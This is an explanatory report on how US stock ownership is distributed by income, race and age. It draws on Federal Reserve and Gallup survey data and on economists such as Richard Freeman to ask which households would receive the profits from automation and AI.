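# Who owns US stocks, and who would receive the income from automation

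## How stock ownership decides who receives automation income

Automation, the use of machines and software to do work that people used to do for pay, can raise how much an economy produces. It also changes who receives the income. A company that needs fewer paid hours keeps more of its revenue as profit, which belongs to the company's owners. In the United States, the owners of large companies are mostly shareholders, the people and institutions that hold stock. Stock, also called equity, is a share in the ownership of a company with a claim on its profits. Some shareholders are billionaires and others are nurses with a few thousand dollars in a workplace retirement plan, so the division of automation's gains depends a good deal on who owns stock and how much they own.

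Economists divide national income into a labor share, which workers receive as wages, salaries and benefits, and a capital share, which goes to owners. Capital income comes from owning things, and includes dividends, interest, rent, business profits and gains in value. For most of modern history, labor received about two dollars for every dollar that went to capital, a pattern the Cambridge economist Nicholas Kaldor noted in the 1960s, according to *How to share the AI windfall* (Free Exchange column, The Economist, 2026).

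The share of US nonfarm business output that goes to workers fell from 65.8 percent in 1947, when the official series began, to 54.1 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to ImpactAlpha's *Designing broad-based ownership of AI to share power along with wealth*. Economists at the Bank of America Institute found that recent productivity gains were accumulating as corporate profits while labor income fell relative to GDP, Fortune reported in 2026. Neither finding shows that automation was the cause, since weaker unions or foreign competition could have the same effect. Both findings do fit the first step of the argument, in which money moves from payrolls to profits.

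### From the payroll to the shareholder

A hypothetical company with 100 million shares buys software that costs $20 million a year and lets it cut its annual wage bill by $100 million. Its pre-tax profit rises by $80 million a year. The 21 percent federal corporate tax takes $16.8 million of that, leaving about 63 cents a share.

The company can pay that money out as a dividend, a cash payment on each share. It can also buy back some of its own shares, which gives each remaining share a larger portion of future profits, or invest the money to try to increase later profits. In each case, the share price tends to rise as soon as investors expect the higher profit to last. If they pay 20 times yearly earnings, a lasting increase of 63 cents in yearly earnings per share adds about $12.60 to the price.

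The price rise and the later dividends are largely the same money, so adding them together would be double counting. The gain goes to people who already held the shares when the news came out. A worker who starts saving a year later pays the higher price and can expect only an ordinary return.

Some of the gain never reaches the company's shareholders. The $20 million goes to the software's maker, and so partly to that company's owners. Competitors can buy the same software and cut their prices, which passes the saving to customers. Some of what shareholders do receive goes to foreigners, who own some American stock.

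### The accounting rule

For any group of households, a short sum captures all this. The group's net gain equals the rise in capital income, times the group's share of the capital that earns it, minus the taxes the group pays on it, minus the wages the group loses:

*G* = (*s* × *C*) − *T* − *W*

Here *G* is the group's net gain over a year, *C* is the rise in the nation's capital income before tax, *s* is the group's share of the capital that produces that rise, *T* is the group's added tax, and *W* is its lost wages. A government payment to the group counts as a negative tax. The formula does not include lower prices, which raise what everyone's income can buy and have to be counted separately.

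Two invented families show how the rule works. Suppose automation raises capital income across the country by $500 billion a year, and the capital that earns it is worth $50 trillion. Every $1,000 of capital then earns an extra $10 a year. The Ortegas live on $60,000 in wages and have $10,000 in a stock fund. The Whitlocks do no paid work and live on $3 million of shares. Automation cuts the Ortegas' pay by 4 percent, or $2,400. Their fund earns an extra $100, on which they pay 15 percent tax, so they end the year $2,315 worse off. The Whitlocks receive an extra $30,000, pay $4,500 in tax on it, and end the year $25,500 better off.

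Both families own stock, but only one gains. The Ortegas would need about $282,000 in their fund to break even. If automation eliminated their whole wage, they would need around $7 million, though automation on that scale would surely raise capital income by more than $500 billion, which would reduce the amount they need.

The same calculation applies to larger groups. Suppose that capital income rises by as much as wages fall. A group that bears half of the wage losses and pays 15 percent tax on its capital income then needs 59 percent of the relevant capital to break even (0.50 divided by 0.85). If capital income rises by twice as much as wages fall, because automation has also made the economy more productive, the group needs 29 percent. Much of the dispute over automation and ownership is about which case is closer to reality.

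A more formal version of the rule appears in Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, a mathematical model of a whole economy. Each household in the model lives on the return on its assets, its wage, and any payment from the government. The return on assets is

*R* = *r* + *θ* × *Π* / *K*

where *r* is the ordinary return on productive capital, *Π* is the extra profit that automation creates, *K* is the total stock of capital and *θ* is the fraction of the extra profit that households at home own. A low-skilled family with plenty of wealth loses wages and recovers some of the loss through *R*. A family without wealth recovers nothing.

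Bayraktar compares a scenario in which automation lowers household consumption with one in which it raises it. A rough reading of US data puts the present economy near the boundary between the two. Ownership is more concentrated in the scenario where consumption falls, but the scenarios also differ in productivity, retraining and how quickly old equipment becomes obsolete, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of ownership.

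The 15 percent tax rate above is uncertain. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) estimates what the federal government would collect if AI's added income went to owners of capital in the top fifth of households. They estimate a tax rate of about 10 percent on new investments that earn just enough to cover their cost of funds. For existing assets and unusually high profits, they estimate 28 percent, because the company pays 21 percent and the shareholder then pays an effective 9 percent on the remainder. They got 15 percent by averaging the two rates and allowing for evasion. The top fifth pays an average rate of 25.9 percent on all its income.

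A tax on shareholders can also lower workers' wages. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, argues that savers who require a certain after-tax return will respond to a higher tax by financing fewer machines until the pre-tax return rises enough to provide it. Workers with less equipment then earn less. In the formula, a larger *T* for shareholders can therefore bring a larger *W* for everyone else. The argument applies while machines still need workers, as they do now, and weakens as machines replace workers outright.

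Only capital that earns the new income counts toward *s*. This can be called robot-producing capital: the factories, chips, software and companies that make and run machines doing work people used to do. "Robot" here includes programs with no body. Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel point out in their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* that a cheap house is capital too, but it plays no part in making computers, robots or energy. A family whose wealth is all in its home can therefore be well off and still have an *s* of zero.

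### Freeman's argument

In *Who owns the robots rules the world* (IZA World of Labor, 2015), the labor economist Richard Freeman argues that workers need to own part of the capital that replaces them. He gives the example of a machine that can replace a worker and earn the same pay. If the worker owns the machine, they keep the income and have the working day free, but if someone else owns it, the owner collects that income and the worker has to look for a new job at lower pay. Freeman concludes that ownership matters more for workers' well-being than how fast machines improve or whose skills they copy.

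Freeman gives an example from his own profession in which a university finds an excellent recorded calculus course and dismisses its calculus lecturer. The lecturer gains directly from the recording only by owning rights to its use or shares in the firm that made it.

Freeman doubted that unions or government redistribution would work, because unions had lost much of their strength and governments with aging populations and tight budgets were not moving toward more redistribution. The remaining option was stock ownership. Workers could own stock through pension funds, mutual funds or shares they bought directly, but Freeman favored a stake in their employer.

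In 1965, Herbert Simon showed that workers gain from labor-saving technology as long as the supply of labor responds less to its price than the supply of capital does. Because machines are easier to multiply than people, labor becomes the scarce input and its pay rises. The record up to then agreed with Simon. Freeman took this older, more optimistic view seriously, but replied that the model treats all workers as alike and leaves out who owns the machines. The disagreement is about whether capital mostly complements labor, with each making the other more useful, or mostly substitutes for labor by replacing it.

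In *Ownership When AI/Robots Do More of the Work* (2018), Freeman turned the argument into three "laws of robo-economics": machines become better substitutes for people over time, their falling cost drives down wages in the work they compete for, and the effect on incomes depends on who owns them. The falling cost creates a difficulty for the thought experiment, though. The paper cites an estimate that robot prices in six rich countries fell by about half between 1990 and 2005. If anyone can buy a copy of the machine that does your job, and copies get cheaper each year, your own machine will not keep earning your old wage, because competition among owners lowers the price of the work and customers gain. Ownership pays best where something keeps copies scarce, such as a patent, a technological lead or a chip shortage.

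### Counting owners and counting dollars

The formula uses shares of stock value, but news reports often give the ownership rate, which is the percentage of adults or families that hold any stock. A family holds stock directly when it owns shares of individual companies outside funds and retirement accounts. It holds stock indirectly when the shares are in a mutual fund, an exchange-traded fund, a managed account or a retirement account such as a 401(k). Both kinds count toward the rate, even if the holding is worth only $50.

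If four of ten households own no stock, five own $10,000 each and one owns $950,000, the ownership rate is 60 percent. When total dividends rise by $10,000, the largest owner gets $9,500 and the other five owners get $100 each. If the four households without stock were each given $100 worth, the ownership rate would rise to 100 percent, but the largest owner would still hold about 95 percent of the value. The ownership rate is useful for counting how many people have some interest in share prices, which matters in politics, but calculating who receives the income requires the share of value that each group holds.

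Averages can mislead in a similar way. The mean is the total divided by the number of families, so one very rich family can raise it a lot. The median is the holding of the family in the middle when families are ranked by holdings. Among families that own stock in the example, the mean holding is about $167,000 and the median is $10,000. In Freeman's 2018 paper, the mean holding among American workers who held stock in their own employer was worth 95 percent of a year's salary, and the median was worth 23 percent. At a 5 percent return, the mean holding would earn about 5 percent of salary a year and the median holding about 1 percent.

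Median and mean income can move in opposite directions. The Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances, carried out every three years, is the main source on what American families own. Between the 2022 and 2025 surveys, median family income rose 7 percent after inflation, while the mean fell 6 percent. According to the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026), this happened because incomes rose modestly toward the bottom and fell toward the top.

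The wealthiest tenth of households and the tenth with the highest income are different sets of people. The wealthiest tenth has the highest net worth, which is what a household owns minus what it owes. A young surgeon with a large salary and larger student loans is in the top tenth by income but not by wealth, while the reverse may be true of a retired couple with $3 million in shares and a modest yearly income. Wealth is the more useful ranking for capital income because the gains go to owners, while lost wages depend on what people earn from work.

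### How people read the ownership figures

Many observers think Americans already have the stake that Freeman wanted for them. Free Exchange notes that anyone invested in a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, owns part of Nvidia and Alphabet and doesn't need to guess which firms will succeed, because successful firms become a larger share of the fund. *Your 401k Is Propping Up the AI Bubble* (Lee, 2026) puts the ten largest companies, nearly all of them tied to AI, at roughly 40 percent of that index.

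Trammell and Patel reply that a family can own too little stock for it to matter. Stock ownership is far more unequal than wealth overall, 42 percent of Americans held no stock in 2022, and small savers mostly can't invest in the young private companies that may grow fastest. If that is right, a fall in wages would far exceed most families' dividends, as it did for the Ortegas.

Others would look first at wages, prices and taxes. Dynan and colleagues describe two possible futures. In one, AI raises pay and capital income in the same proportion, so a family can do well without owning any stock. In the other, all the added income goes to capital owners in the top fifth, and what everyone else receives would depend heavily on what the government taxes and how it spends the money.

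## What share of Americans own stock

A little over half of Americans own stock. In the Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances (SCF), 56 percent of families held some stock in 2025, according to *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025* (Beren 2026). The Motley Fool's *How many Americans own stock?* reports that the polling company Gallup found 58 percent of adults owned stock in April 2026. A second Federal Reserve survey, from October 2025, has no figure for stock ownership itself, but 61 percent of adults in it had a retirement account. The three figures are close partly by coincidence, because the surveys differ in whom they count and what they treat as owning stock.

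### The Survey of Consumer Finances

The Federal Reserve (2026) published the results of its 2025 survey on October 9. It has run the survey the same way since 1989, which makes it the best source for comparisons over long periods. The survey's unit is the family, meaning the person or couple at the economic center of a household and everyone there who depends on them financially. One member answers for the whole family. Interviewers ask how the money in each of the family's accounts is invested, so a stock fund inside a 401(k) counts even if the owner doesn't think of it as stock.

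One of the survey's two samples is a random selection of addresses across the country. It would include very few rich families, who also refuse interviews more often, so staff use tax records to add a second sample of families whose income suggests a large fortune. The survey gives these added families less weight so that they count in proportion to their real numbers. It excludes the 400 richest Americans on the Forbes list.

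The extra sample greatly affects estimates of dollar totals but barely affects the ownership rate, because the richest 1 percent of families can change that rate by at most one percentage point.

About 4,600 families took part in 2022. With a sample of that size, random sampling alone produces an error of roughly 1.5 percentage points either way for a rate near 58 percent, and the survey's weights probably increase that error.

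The 56 percent figure includes families that hold stock in any form. Beren reports that only 19 percent of families held stock directly in 2025, down from 21 percent in 2022. A nurse whose only stock is an S&P 500 fund in her 401(k) is among the 56 percent but not the 19 percent. The wider figure is the right one for asking who receives automation's profits, because stock held through a fund carries the same claim on profits as stock held directly.

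### Gallup's April poll

Gallup interviews adults by telephone every April. In 2026 it interviewed 1,001 people between April 1 and 15, at least 80 percent of them on cell phones. Gallup (2026) reports a margin of error of 4 percentage points, which means that about 95 in 100 such polls would land within 4 points of the result of interviewing every adult. Gallup weights the sample to match the population on age, education, race, region and party identification, among other things.

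Gallup asks people whether they have money in the stock market "personally, or jointly with a spouse". It counts individual stocks, stock mutual funds, and self-directed 401(k)s or IRAs, in which the saver chooses the investments.

Gallup publishes a new figure every year, while the SCF produces one every three years and takes about a year to publish it. But Gallup relies on one broad question instead of asking about each account, as SCF interviewers do.

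### The Fed's survey of household well-being

The Survey of Household Economics and Decisionmaking (SHED) is an online survey that the Federal Reserve has run every autumn since 2013. Its report *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* (2026) covers the latest round, which 12,934 adults answered between October 17 and 28, 2025. They belong to a standing panel that the research firm Ipsos recruits by mail from randomly chosen addresses. Ipsos lends a device and internet access to members who have none.

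The sample is large, and weighting reduces its precision only slightly compared with a simple random sample (the design effect is 1.14), so the margin of error on the 61 percent figure is about 0.9 points. Refusals are a bigger concern. The response rate was 4.1 percent, counting everyone who declined at any stage from joining the panel to answering this survey. Weighting can correct for the age or income of the people who declined, but it can't fully correct the results if careful savers are more likely to answer surveys about saving.

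SHED respondents select the kinds of assets they have. Sixty-one percent had a tax-favored retirement account, and 37 percent had "stocks, bonds, ETFs, or mutual funds" outside one. Neither figure measures stock ownership, because a retirement account or a fund outside one may hold only bonds or cash.

The two can't be added either, because many people have both. Between 61 and 85 percent of adults have at least one. The upper limit is the share with any asset on the survey's list, which also includes pensions, homes and savings accounts. The Motley Fool infers from the 37 percent that most stock owners hold their stock through retirement accounts rather than a brokerage account. That may well be true, but it doesn't follow. If 58 percent of adults own stock and 37 percent have some outside retirement accounts, as many as six in ten owners could be among that 37 percent.

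### Why the figures differ

Counting adults usually gives a higher rate than counting families, because couples are more likely than single people to own stock and each couple counts as two adults. If four of five couples and two of five single people own stock, then six of the ten families own stock (60 percent), but ten of the 15 adults do (67 percent). Gallup's *What Percentage of Americans Own Stock?* (2025) reports that 77 percent of married adults own stock, compared with 49 percent of unmarried adults.

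Young adults who live with their parents have the opposite effect. In the SHED, 49 percent of adults under 30 lived with a parent. One of them may tell Gallup that they own no stock, even though their parents have a large 401(k). The SCF either includes that person in the parents' family or leaves them out, so they don't add a separate "no".

Gallup's restriction to self-directed accounts probably lowers its figure a little. Some employers choose the investments for the whole plan, and workers in those plans may answer "no" even if they own a lot of stock.

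Others don't know they own stock. Many employers enroll new staff automatically and put their savings in a fund that mixes stocks and bonds based on when they expect to retire. A person who never picked that fund may not think of it as money in the stock market. There is a hint of this in Gallup's April 2026 poll, in which 60 percent of adults had money in a retirement savings plan but 58 percent owned stock in any form. Since the stock question also covers brokerage accounts, one would expect the stock figure to be higher unless many people with plans answered "no" to it. The two-point gap could also be chance.

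None of the three surveys counts a traditional pension as stock ownership, although pension funds hold a lot of stock. A traditional, or defined benefit, pension promises a fixed payment, so a rise in profits does not raise the retiree's check. In the SHED, 29 percent of adults had such a pension.

Other published rates measure different things. The Investment Company Institute (ICI), the trade association for investment funds, reports in *Ownership of Mutual Funds and Shareholder Sentiment, 2025* (2025) that 56.4 percent of households owned funds. That is almost the same as the SCF's figure for stock, but it includes households that own only bond funds and leaves out those that own only individual shares. The SEC's *U.S. Households' Participation in Capital Markets* (2025) uses the SCF's data but also counts bonds, savings bonds and money market funds.

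The SCF is the best source for this report. Families pool wages and investments, so the family is the natural unit for comparing lost pay with added capital income. The SCF also records dollar amounts as well as ownership. Gallup is useful for more recent figures, and the SHED for ownership by age and type of account.

### Did ownership fall?

The SCF and Gallup both show a recent decline in stock ownership, but both declines are too small to be sure of. Gallup's figure fell from 62 percent in April 2025 to 58 percent in April 2026, which the Motley Fool calls the first meaningful decline since 2016.

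The 4-point margin applies to one poll. When two polls are compared, both contribute error, and the margin on the difference is

√(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points,

assuming the 2025 poll had the same margin. A drop of 4 points is inside that. If ownership had not changed at all, two such polls would still differ by 4 points or more about one time in six.

Gallup's readings for 2023, 2024 and 2025 were 61, 62 and 62 percent. Their average is a steadier baseline than a single poll, and the 2026 reading is 3.7 points below it, within the margin of error of about 4.6 points. The retirement plan question in the same poll suggests no change, with 59 percent answering "yes" in 2025 and 60 percent in 2026. The drop could be real, and one or two more April polls would help show whether it is.

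The SCF's fall from 58 to 56 percent is also borderline, because with about 4,600 families in each sample, the margin of error on the difference is around 2 points, before any allowance for the weights. The fall in direct ownership, from 21 to 19 percent, is slightly firmer because rates far from 50 percent have smaller sampling errors. It probably reflects a partial reversal of the jump from 15.2 percent in 2019 to 21 percent in 2022, the largest change between surveys on record. According to Beren, the Federal Reserve thinks part of that jump was temporary.

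Gallup's rate was higher in 2025 than in 2022, while the SCF's was lower, so whether stock ownership appears to be spreading or shrinking depends on the survey.

### The trend since 1989

Stock ownership has clearly risen over the longer term. Roughly a third of families owned stock in 1989. The share climbed through the 1990s as 401(k) plans spread, and reached 53 percent during the dot-com boom and again just before the 2008 financial crisis, according to Axios' *A record share of U.S. households now own stocks* (2023). It fell to about 49 percent in 2013, recovered to 53 percent by 2019 and reached a record 58 percent in 2022. Even after the latest dip, it is higher than in any survey before 2022. Axios reports that the rates in Britain, France, Germany and Canada are all much lower.

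Nearly all of the long-run increase in stock ownership came through funds and retirement accounts. The rate of direct ownership was about 15 percent in 2019, so the Motley Fool's description of it as flat at around 20 percent for three decades is only roughly right.

Gallup's series looks quite different because it began in 1998, after much of the climb had already happened. Ownership averaged 62 percent from 2001 to 2007, fell after the financial crisis to a low of 52 percent in both 2013 and 2016, and did not get back above 60 percent until 2023. By Gallup's measure, stock ownership is about where it was 20 years ago, while the SCF shows a rise of a few percentage points over that time.

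The gap between the two surveys has also changed. Gallup's average for 2001 to 2007 was 9 points above the SCF's peak in those years, but in 2013 the gap was only about 3 points. No fixed adjustment converts one series into the other, so a trend has to come from a single survey. Even then, a change in method can distort the trend. ICI warns that its fund ownership figures are higher than those from before 2022 because it changed how it runs its survey.

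### Who owns stock and who does not

The national rate is an average across groups whose rates differ widely. The table combines Gallup's 2024 and 2025 polls with the 2022 SCF. The SCF figures by income come from *58% of Americans Own Stocks* (Beren 2026), and those by race from the Pew Research Center.

| Group | Adults owning stock, Gallup, 2024–25 (%) | Families owning stock, SCF, 2022 (%) |
|---|---|---|
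| Household income under $50,000 | 28 | – |
| Household income $100,000 or more | 87 | – |
| Bottom half of families by income | – | 34 |
| Top tenth of families by income | – | 95 |
| High school education or less | 42 | – |
| College graduates | 84 | – |
| White | 70 | 66 |
| Black | 53 | 39 |
| Hispanic | 38 | 28 |

Income and education divide Americans most sharply. Gallup found no difference between men and women, or between the political parties.

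The income gap in stock ownership matters for automation because a family without stock usually has no added profits to offset lost wages. In 2025, 44 percent of families owned no stock. In 2022, about two in three families in the bottom half by income owned none.

The racial groups rank in the same order in both surveys, but the gaps between them differ in size. Gallup's rate for Black adults is 14 points above the SCF's rate for Black families. Gallup's combined polls probably included only about 240 Black adults, which would give a margin of error of around 8 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The SCF figure is also older, and it counts families rather than adults, which may matter because a married couple counts as two adults but one family.

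The pattern by age differs between retirement accounts and other investments. In the Federal Reserve's SHED, 28 percent of adults aged 18 to 24 had a retirement account, as did 63 percent of those aged 25 to 54 and 73 percent of those aged 55 to 64. The share falls to 62 percent among people 65 and older, some of whom have spent their savings or worked in jobs with a traditional pension. The share with investments outside retirement accounts rises with age, from 18 percent in the youngest group to 48 percent in the oldest.

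Some of this difference by age exists because most people start saving when they start earning. Stock ownership is therefore most common among people who have retired or are close to retiring. Sudden, widespread automation would affect the youngest workers when they had decades of wages to lose and had barely begun to buy stock.

### The mistake in "156 million owners"

The New York Sun's *156.4 Million American Adults Love the New S&P 500 Record High* shows how people tend to use the ownership rate. Its headline figure matches Gallup's 58 percent, converted into a number of people, and its summary presents ordinary working people as participants in the market alongside the wealthy. The figure is a reasonable count of people with something to gain from a rising market, but it would be a mistake to assume that they share the gains even roughly equally.

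Suppose, as in the earlier example, that automation adds $500 billion a year to capital income, and that all of it goes to American households through the stock they own. If 56 percent of the country's roughly 135 million households own stock and they split the income equally, each would receive about $6,600 a year, enough to make up for a sizable pay cut.

Stock ownership is much more concentrated than that. The wealthiest tenth of households holds about 87 percent of household stock, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026), so it would collect $435 billion, or about $32,000 per household. The other owners, about 63 million households, would share the remaining $65 billion, or roughly $1,000 each. Most of them would get less than that average, because the better-off among them hold most of the remaining stock. The 44 percent of households that own no stock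 would get nothing.

A change in the ownership rate doesn't necessarily alter that division much either. If Gallup's 4-point drop was real, nearly 11 million adults stopped owning stock within a year. The poorer half of households owns about 1 percent of all household stock, according to the Motley Fool, citing Federal Reserve data. If everyone who left the market came from that half, they had owned at most about 1 percent of the stock, and probably far less.

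## How much stock the owners hold

American families that owned shares directly in 2025 held a median of $30,000 and a mean of $524,300 in those shares, according to *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly* (Beren, 2026). Neither figure includes stock in funds or retirement accounts, where most owners keep most of their stock.

The table's breakdown of all stock by income group comes from the 2022 survey and the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2019 to 2022*. The medians by race come from the Pew Research Center, and the median for the lowest fifth by income comes from the Tax Policy Center (2023). Both use the same survey. All amounts are in 2025 dollars, which makes them about 9.3 percent higher than the published 2022 figures. The survey ranks families by usual income, what they receive in a normal year, so a bad year doesn't move a family into a lower group.

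| Families that own stock | Survey | Median holding | Mean holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct stock only | 2025 | $30,000 | $524,300 |
| Direct stock only | 2022 | $16,400 | $442,000 |
| All stock, every owner | 2022 | $56,900 | $538,000 |
| All stock, lowest fifth by income | 2022 | about $8,700 | – |
| All stock, bottom half by income | 2022 | $13,800 | $89,000 |
| All stock, next four tenths by income | 2022 | $58,200 | $238,000 |
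| All stock, top tenth by income | 2022 | $664,800 | $2,338,000 |
| All stock, White | 2022 | $74,100 | – |
| All stock, Hispanic | 2022 | $26,800 | – |
| All stock, Black | 2022 | $18,000 | – |

The median owner in the top tenth by income held 48 times as much stock as the median owner in the bottom half. Holdings also varied widely within each group. Among owners in the bottom half, the mean holding was more than six times the median, probably in part because that half included retired people with modest incomes and large portfolios.

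### Why the median rose in 2025

The median direct holding rose 83 percent after inflation between the two surveys, from $16,400 to $30,000. Rising share prices and families with small holdings selling all their stock could have caused this increase, even if no family bought shares.

The price effect is easier to estimate. Beren reports that a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained about 43 percent from the start of 2022 to the end of 2025. After inflation, the gain was about 31 percent, which would lift a $16,400 holding to about $21,500. The estimate depends on the starting date, because the index fell by about a fifth during 2022, while interviews were under way. A family interviewed that December would have reported a lower value for the same shares than one interviewed in the spring. Measured from the end of 2022, the real gain is about 60 percent, which would lift a $16,400 holding to about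 $26,000.

The median holding among stock-owning families can rise when small holders sell all their stock. Suppose five families hold $1,000, $5,000, $16,000, $50,000 and $1 million, so the median is $16,000. If the two smallest holders sell everything, the median of the remaining three is $50,000, although no family has become richer.

In the real data, 21 of every 100 families held stock directly in 2022 and 19 did in 2025. The median holder is the 11th largest of 21 and the 10th largest of 19, so if the two families who left were the smallest holders, the median moved up one place in the ranking. The size of that gain depends on how holdings are spread out. Wealth is often roughly assumed to follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the holdings follow a bell curve. With one fitted to the 2022 median and mean, the 10th holder has about a third more stock than the 11th.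 A one-third rise on top of the 31 percent from prices gives a median of about $29,000, close to the actual figure.

That calculation probably overstates the effect of departures, because the families who left can't all have had the smallest accounts. Rising prices alone explain between a third and three quarters of the $13,600 increase, depending on the starting date, and departures are the most likely source of much of the rest.

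Directly held stock per American family, including families with none, rose 7 percent between 2022 and 2025, from about $93,000 to just under $100,000, while the market rose 31 percent. This average is the share of families who own stock directly multiplied by their mean holding. Large holders may have sold shares or moved money into funds. The survey may also have interviewed fewer people with very large portfolios, which can shift the mean a great deal.

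The 83 percent rise mostly reversed an earlier fall. In 2019 the median direct holding was about $31,700 in 2025 dollars, slightly more than in 2025, even though share prices rose a lot in between. The median fell by half from 2019 to 2022 as newcomers with small accounts bought their first shares, and it recovered as some of them left.

The same problem affects the figures for all stock. From 2013 to 2022 the median holding of owners in the bottom half by income fell 1 percent after inflation, while the mean rose 19 percent. The Federal Reserve warns that new participants with small holdings could have pushed both the median and the mean down, so the median could have stayed flat even if every existing owner got richer. In the top tenth by income, both measures rose about 70 percent. Nearly everyone in that group already owned stock, so newcomers can't have affected the figures much.

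### The middle family, counting those with no stock

Published medians of stock holdings cover only families that own stock. A median for all American families has to include those that own none.

In 2025, 44 of every 100 families owned no stock. If the 100 are ranked from the smallest holding to the largest, the middle family, the 50th, is the sixth of the 56 owners. That puts it at about the 11th percentile of owners, so about 89 percent of owners hold more stock than it does.

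In the 2022 survey, 42 of every 100 families owned no stock. The bottom half by income included 17 owners, and half of those, eight or nine families, held no more than the group's median of $13,800. Together with the 42, that makes 50 or 51 families, so the 50th family, ranked by stock holdings, can't have held more than $13,800. It must have held less, because some higher-income families also have small accounts. Fitting a lognormal distribution to each income group gives an estimate of about $5,500 for the 50th family, roughly a tenth of the published median of $56,900 among owners.

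How much stock the middle family held in 2025 depends on which families left the market. If the smallest holders left, the middle family is the same one as before, and its stock rose only with prices, to about $7,000. If families left evenly from all sizes of account, the middle family ranks lower among the remaining owners and holds about $5,000. The true figure is probably between the two, and the error from the lognormal assumption could be as large as the gap between them.

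This way of counting helps with comparisons over time. When a family with $500 in shares sells them all, the median holding among owners goes up, but the holding of the 50th family in the whole population does not change.

The correction matters most in groups where few families own stock. In 2022 only about a third of families in the bottom half by income owned any, so the middle family in that half held nothing, and the $13,800 in the table is the holding of a family well above the middle. The middle Black family and the middle Hispanic family also held nothing. The middle White family held about as much as a family at the 24th percentile of White owners. The correction changes little in the top tenth by income, where nearly every family owned stock.

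Including families that own no stock also lowers the mean, but by a much smaller percentage than it lowers the median. In 2022, the mean across all families was about $310,000, more than 50 times what the middle family held.

### What a typical holding pays in a year

It is reasonable to assume that dividends and share buybacks at large American companies together come to 3 percent of the shares' value a year. An owner has to sell a few shares to get the buyback part in cash.

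If stock holdings rose with the index after 2022, the median owner had about $74,000 in 2025, which would pay around $2,200 a year. The median owner in the bottom half by income would have had $18,000, paying $540, and the median owner in the top tenth $870,000, paying $26,000. The middle family in the whole country, with $5,000 to $7,000, would receive $150 to $210.

If automation raised company profits enough to increase payouts by half, the median owner in the top tenth by income would receive an extra $13,000 a year. The median owner overall would receive an extra $1,100, and the middle family about $75 to $105.

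The 3 percent rate is debatable. If companies paid out everything they earned, and shares cost 20 times earnings as in the earlier example, the rate would be 5 percent and the middle family would get $250 to $350 a year. Holdings have also grown since the survey. Liverance (2026) reports in *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead of 4 in 5 American* that household stock holdings rose by $10.7 trillion in the second quarter of 2026. Most of that went to large holders. Even if the middle family's holdings grew by 30 percent, its yearly payout at the 3 percent rate would rise by only about $50 or $60.

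### How much of the gap is age

Some of the inequality in holdings comes from differences in age. A 28-year-old with $4,000 in a 401(k) may eventually have as much as a 62-year-old colleague with $300,000.

This effect can be large even without lasting inequality. If everyone starts work at 25, puts $3,000 a year into stock, and earns 5 percent a year after inflation, each worker has about $38,000 at 35, $99,000 at 45, $199,000 at 55 and $362,000 at 65. The 65-year-olds have almost ten times as much as the 35-year-olds, although everyone saves the same amount each year and earns the same return. A survey of this population would show a wide gap between the median and the largest holdings.

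Actual wealth also rises with age. The 2025 median net worth was $33,000 for families headed by someone under 35, $155,600 at 35 to 44, $253,700 at 45 to 54, $411,900 at 55 to 64, $431,300 at 65 to 74, and $504,900 at 75 and older (Beren 2026, *Median Net Worth by Age, According to the Fed*). These figures count everything a family owns, including its home, minus its debts, so they are only a rough guide to how much stock it holds.

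But age can't account for most of the concentration. If the example has equal numbers of workers at each age, the tenth with the most stock, those over 61, holds about a quarter of it, while the wealthiest tenth of American households holds about 87 percent of US households' stock.

Comparing families of the same age leads to a similar conclusion. Liverance calculates that a family needed about $2.54 million to be in the wealthiest tenth in 2025, nearly 12 times the median for all families. Among families aged 55 to 64, the threshold was about $3.46 million, a little over eight times that group's median of $411,900. Restricting the comparison to this age group reduces the ratio by less than a third. About a third of families in the group were worth $1 million or more. Most families in the group's lower half have few working years left to catch up.

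Research quoted in Exploring the Problem Space's *Wealth and Age Part III: The Role of Financial Assets* found that families aged 75 and over were much richer relative to everyone else in 2022 than in 1983. The value of stock rose for both the oldest and the youngest families, but far more for the oldest. Rising homeownership among the old and changes in mortgage debt also contributed. This suggests that the age gap doesn't depend only on how long people have been saving, since it should then have stayed about the same from one generation to the next.

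The latest survey continued that trend. *The Fed Says Americans 75 and Older Are Now the Richest* (FitzGerald 2026) reports that median net worth among families 75 and older rose 37 percent between 2022 and 2025, overtaking that of families aged 65 to 74. The Federal Reserve found that this was mainly because retirement accounts grew in value, rather than because wealthier people had reached 75. The median for families under 35 fell 23 percent over the same three years. That loss came mostly from private businesses whose value had jumped during the pandemic, so it is weak evidence about whether young people are saving less in stock.

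The life-cycle explanation also depends on wages. The 28-year-old catches up with the older colleague only by putting part of a paycheck into stock for more than 30 years. If automation cut wages early in that period, the gap between them would become permanent.

Differences by income and race last longer than differences by age. From 2022 to 2025, median net worth fell 6 percent for the lowest fifth of earners and rose 31 percent for the top tenth, according to International Business Times' *Key Takeaways From The Fed's 2025 Survey Of Consumer Finances* (2026). ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026) describes the group whose median rose 31 percent, to $3.6 million, as the richest tenth of families. That must mean the tenth with the highest incomes, because the median for the tenth with the highest net worth was already about $4.1 million in 2022,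 in the same dollars.

In 1989 the median White household had about 18 times the net worth of the median Black household, according to figures in *The Median Wealth of Black U.S. Households Has Fallen by a Quarter* (DeSilver, 2026). The ratio was 8 in 2007, about 6 in 2022 and 9 in 2025. White households are older on average, which explains some of the difference in any one year. But someone who was 30 in 1989 was 66 in 2025, so a gap that existed only because Black households were younger would have closed by then.

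## How much of the stock the wealthiest tenth holds

The wealthiest tenth of American households held about 88 percent of household stock in the second quarter of 2026. Liverance reports that the next four tenths held 11 percent and the poorer half held 0.6 percent. These figures leave out stock in 401(k)s and similar workplace plans. They come from the Distributional Financial Accounts (DFA), the Federal Reserve's quarterly estimates of how much of each asset each wealth group owns.

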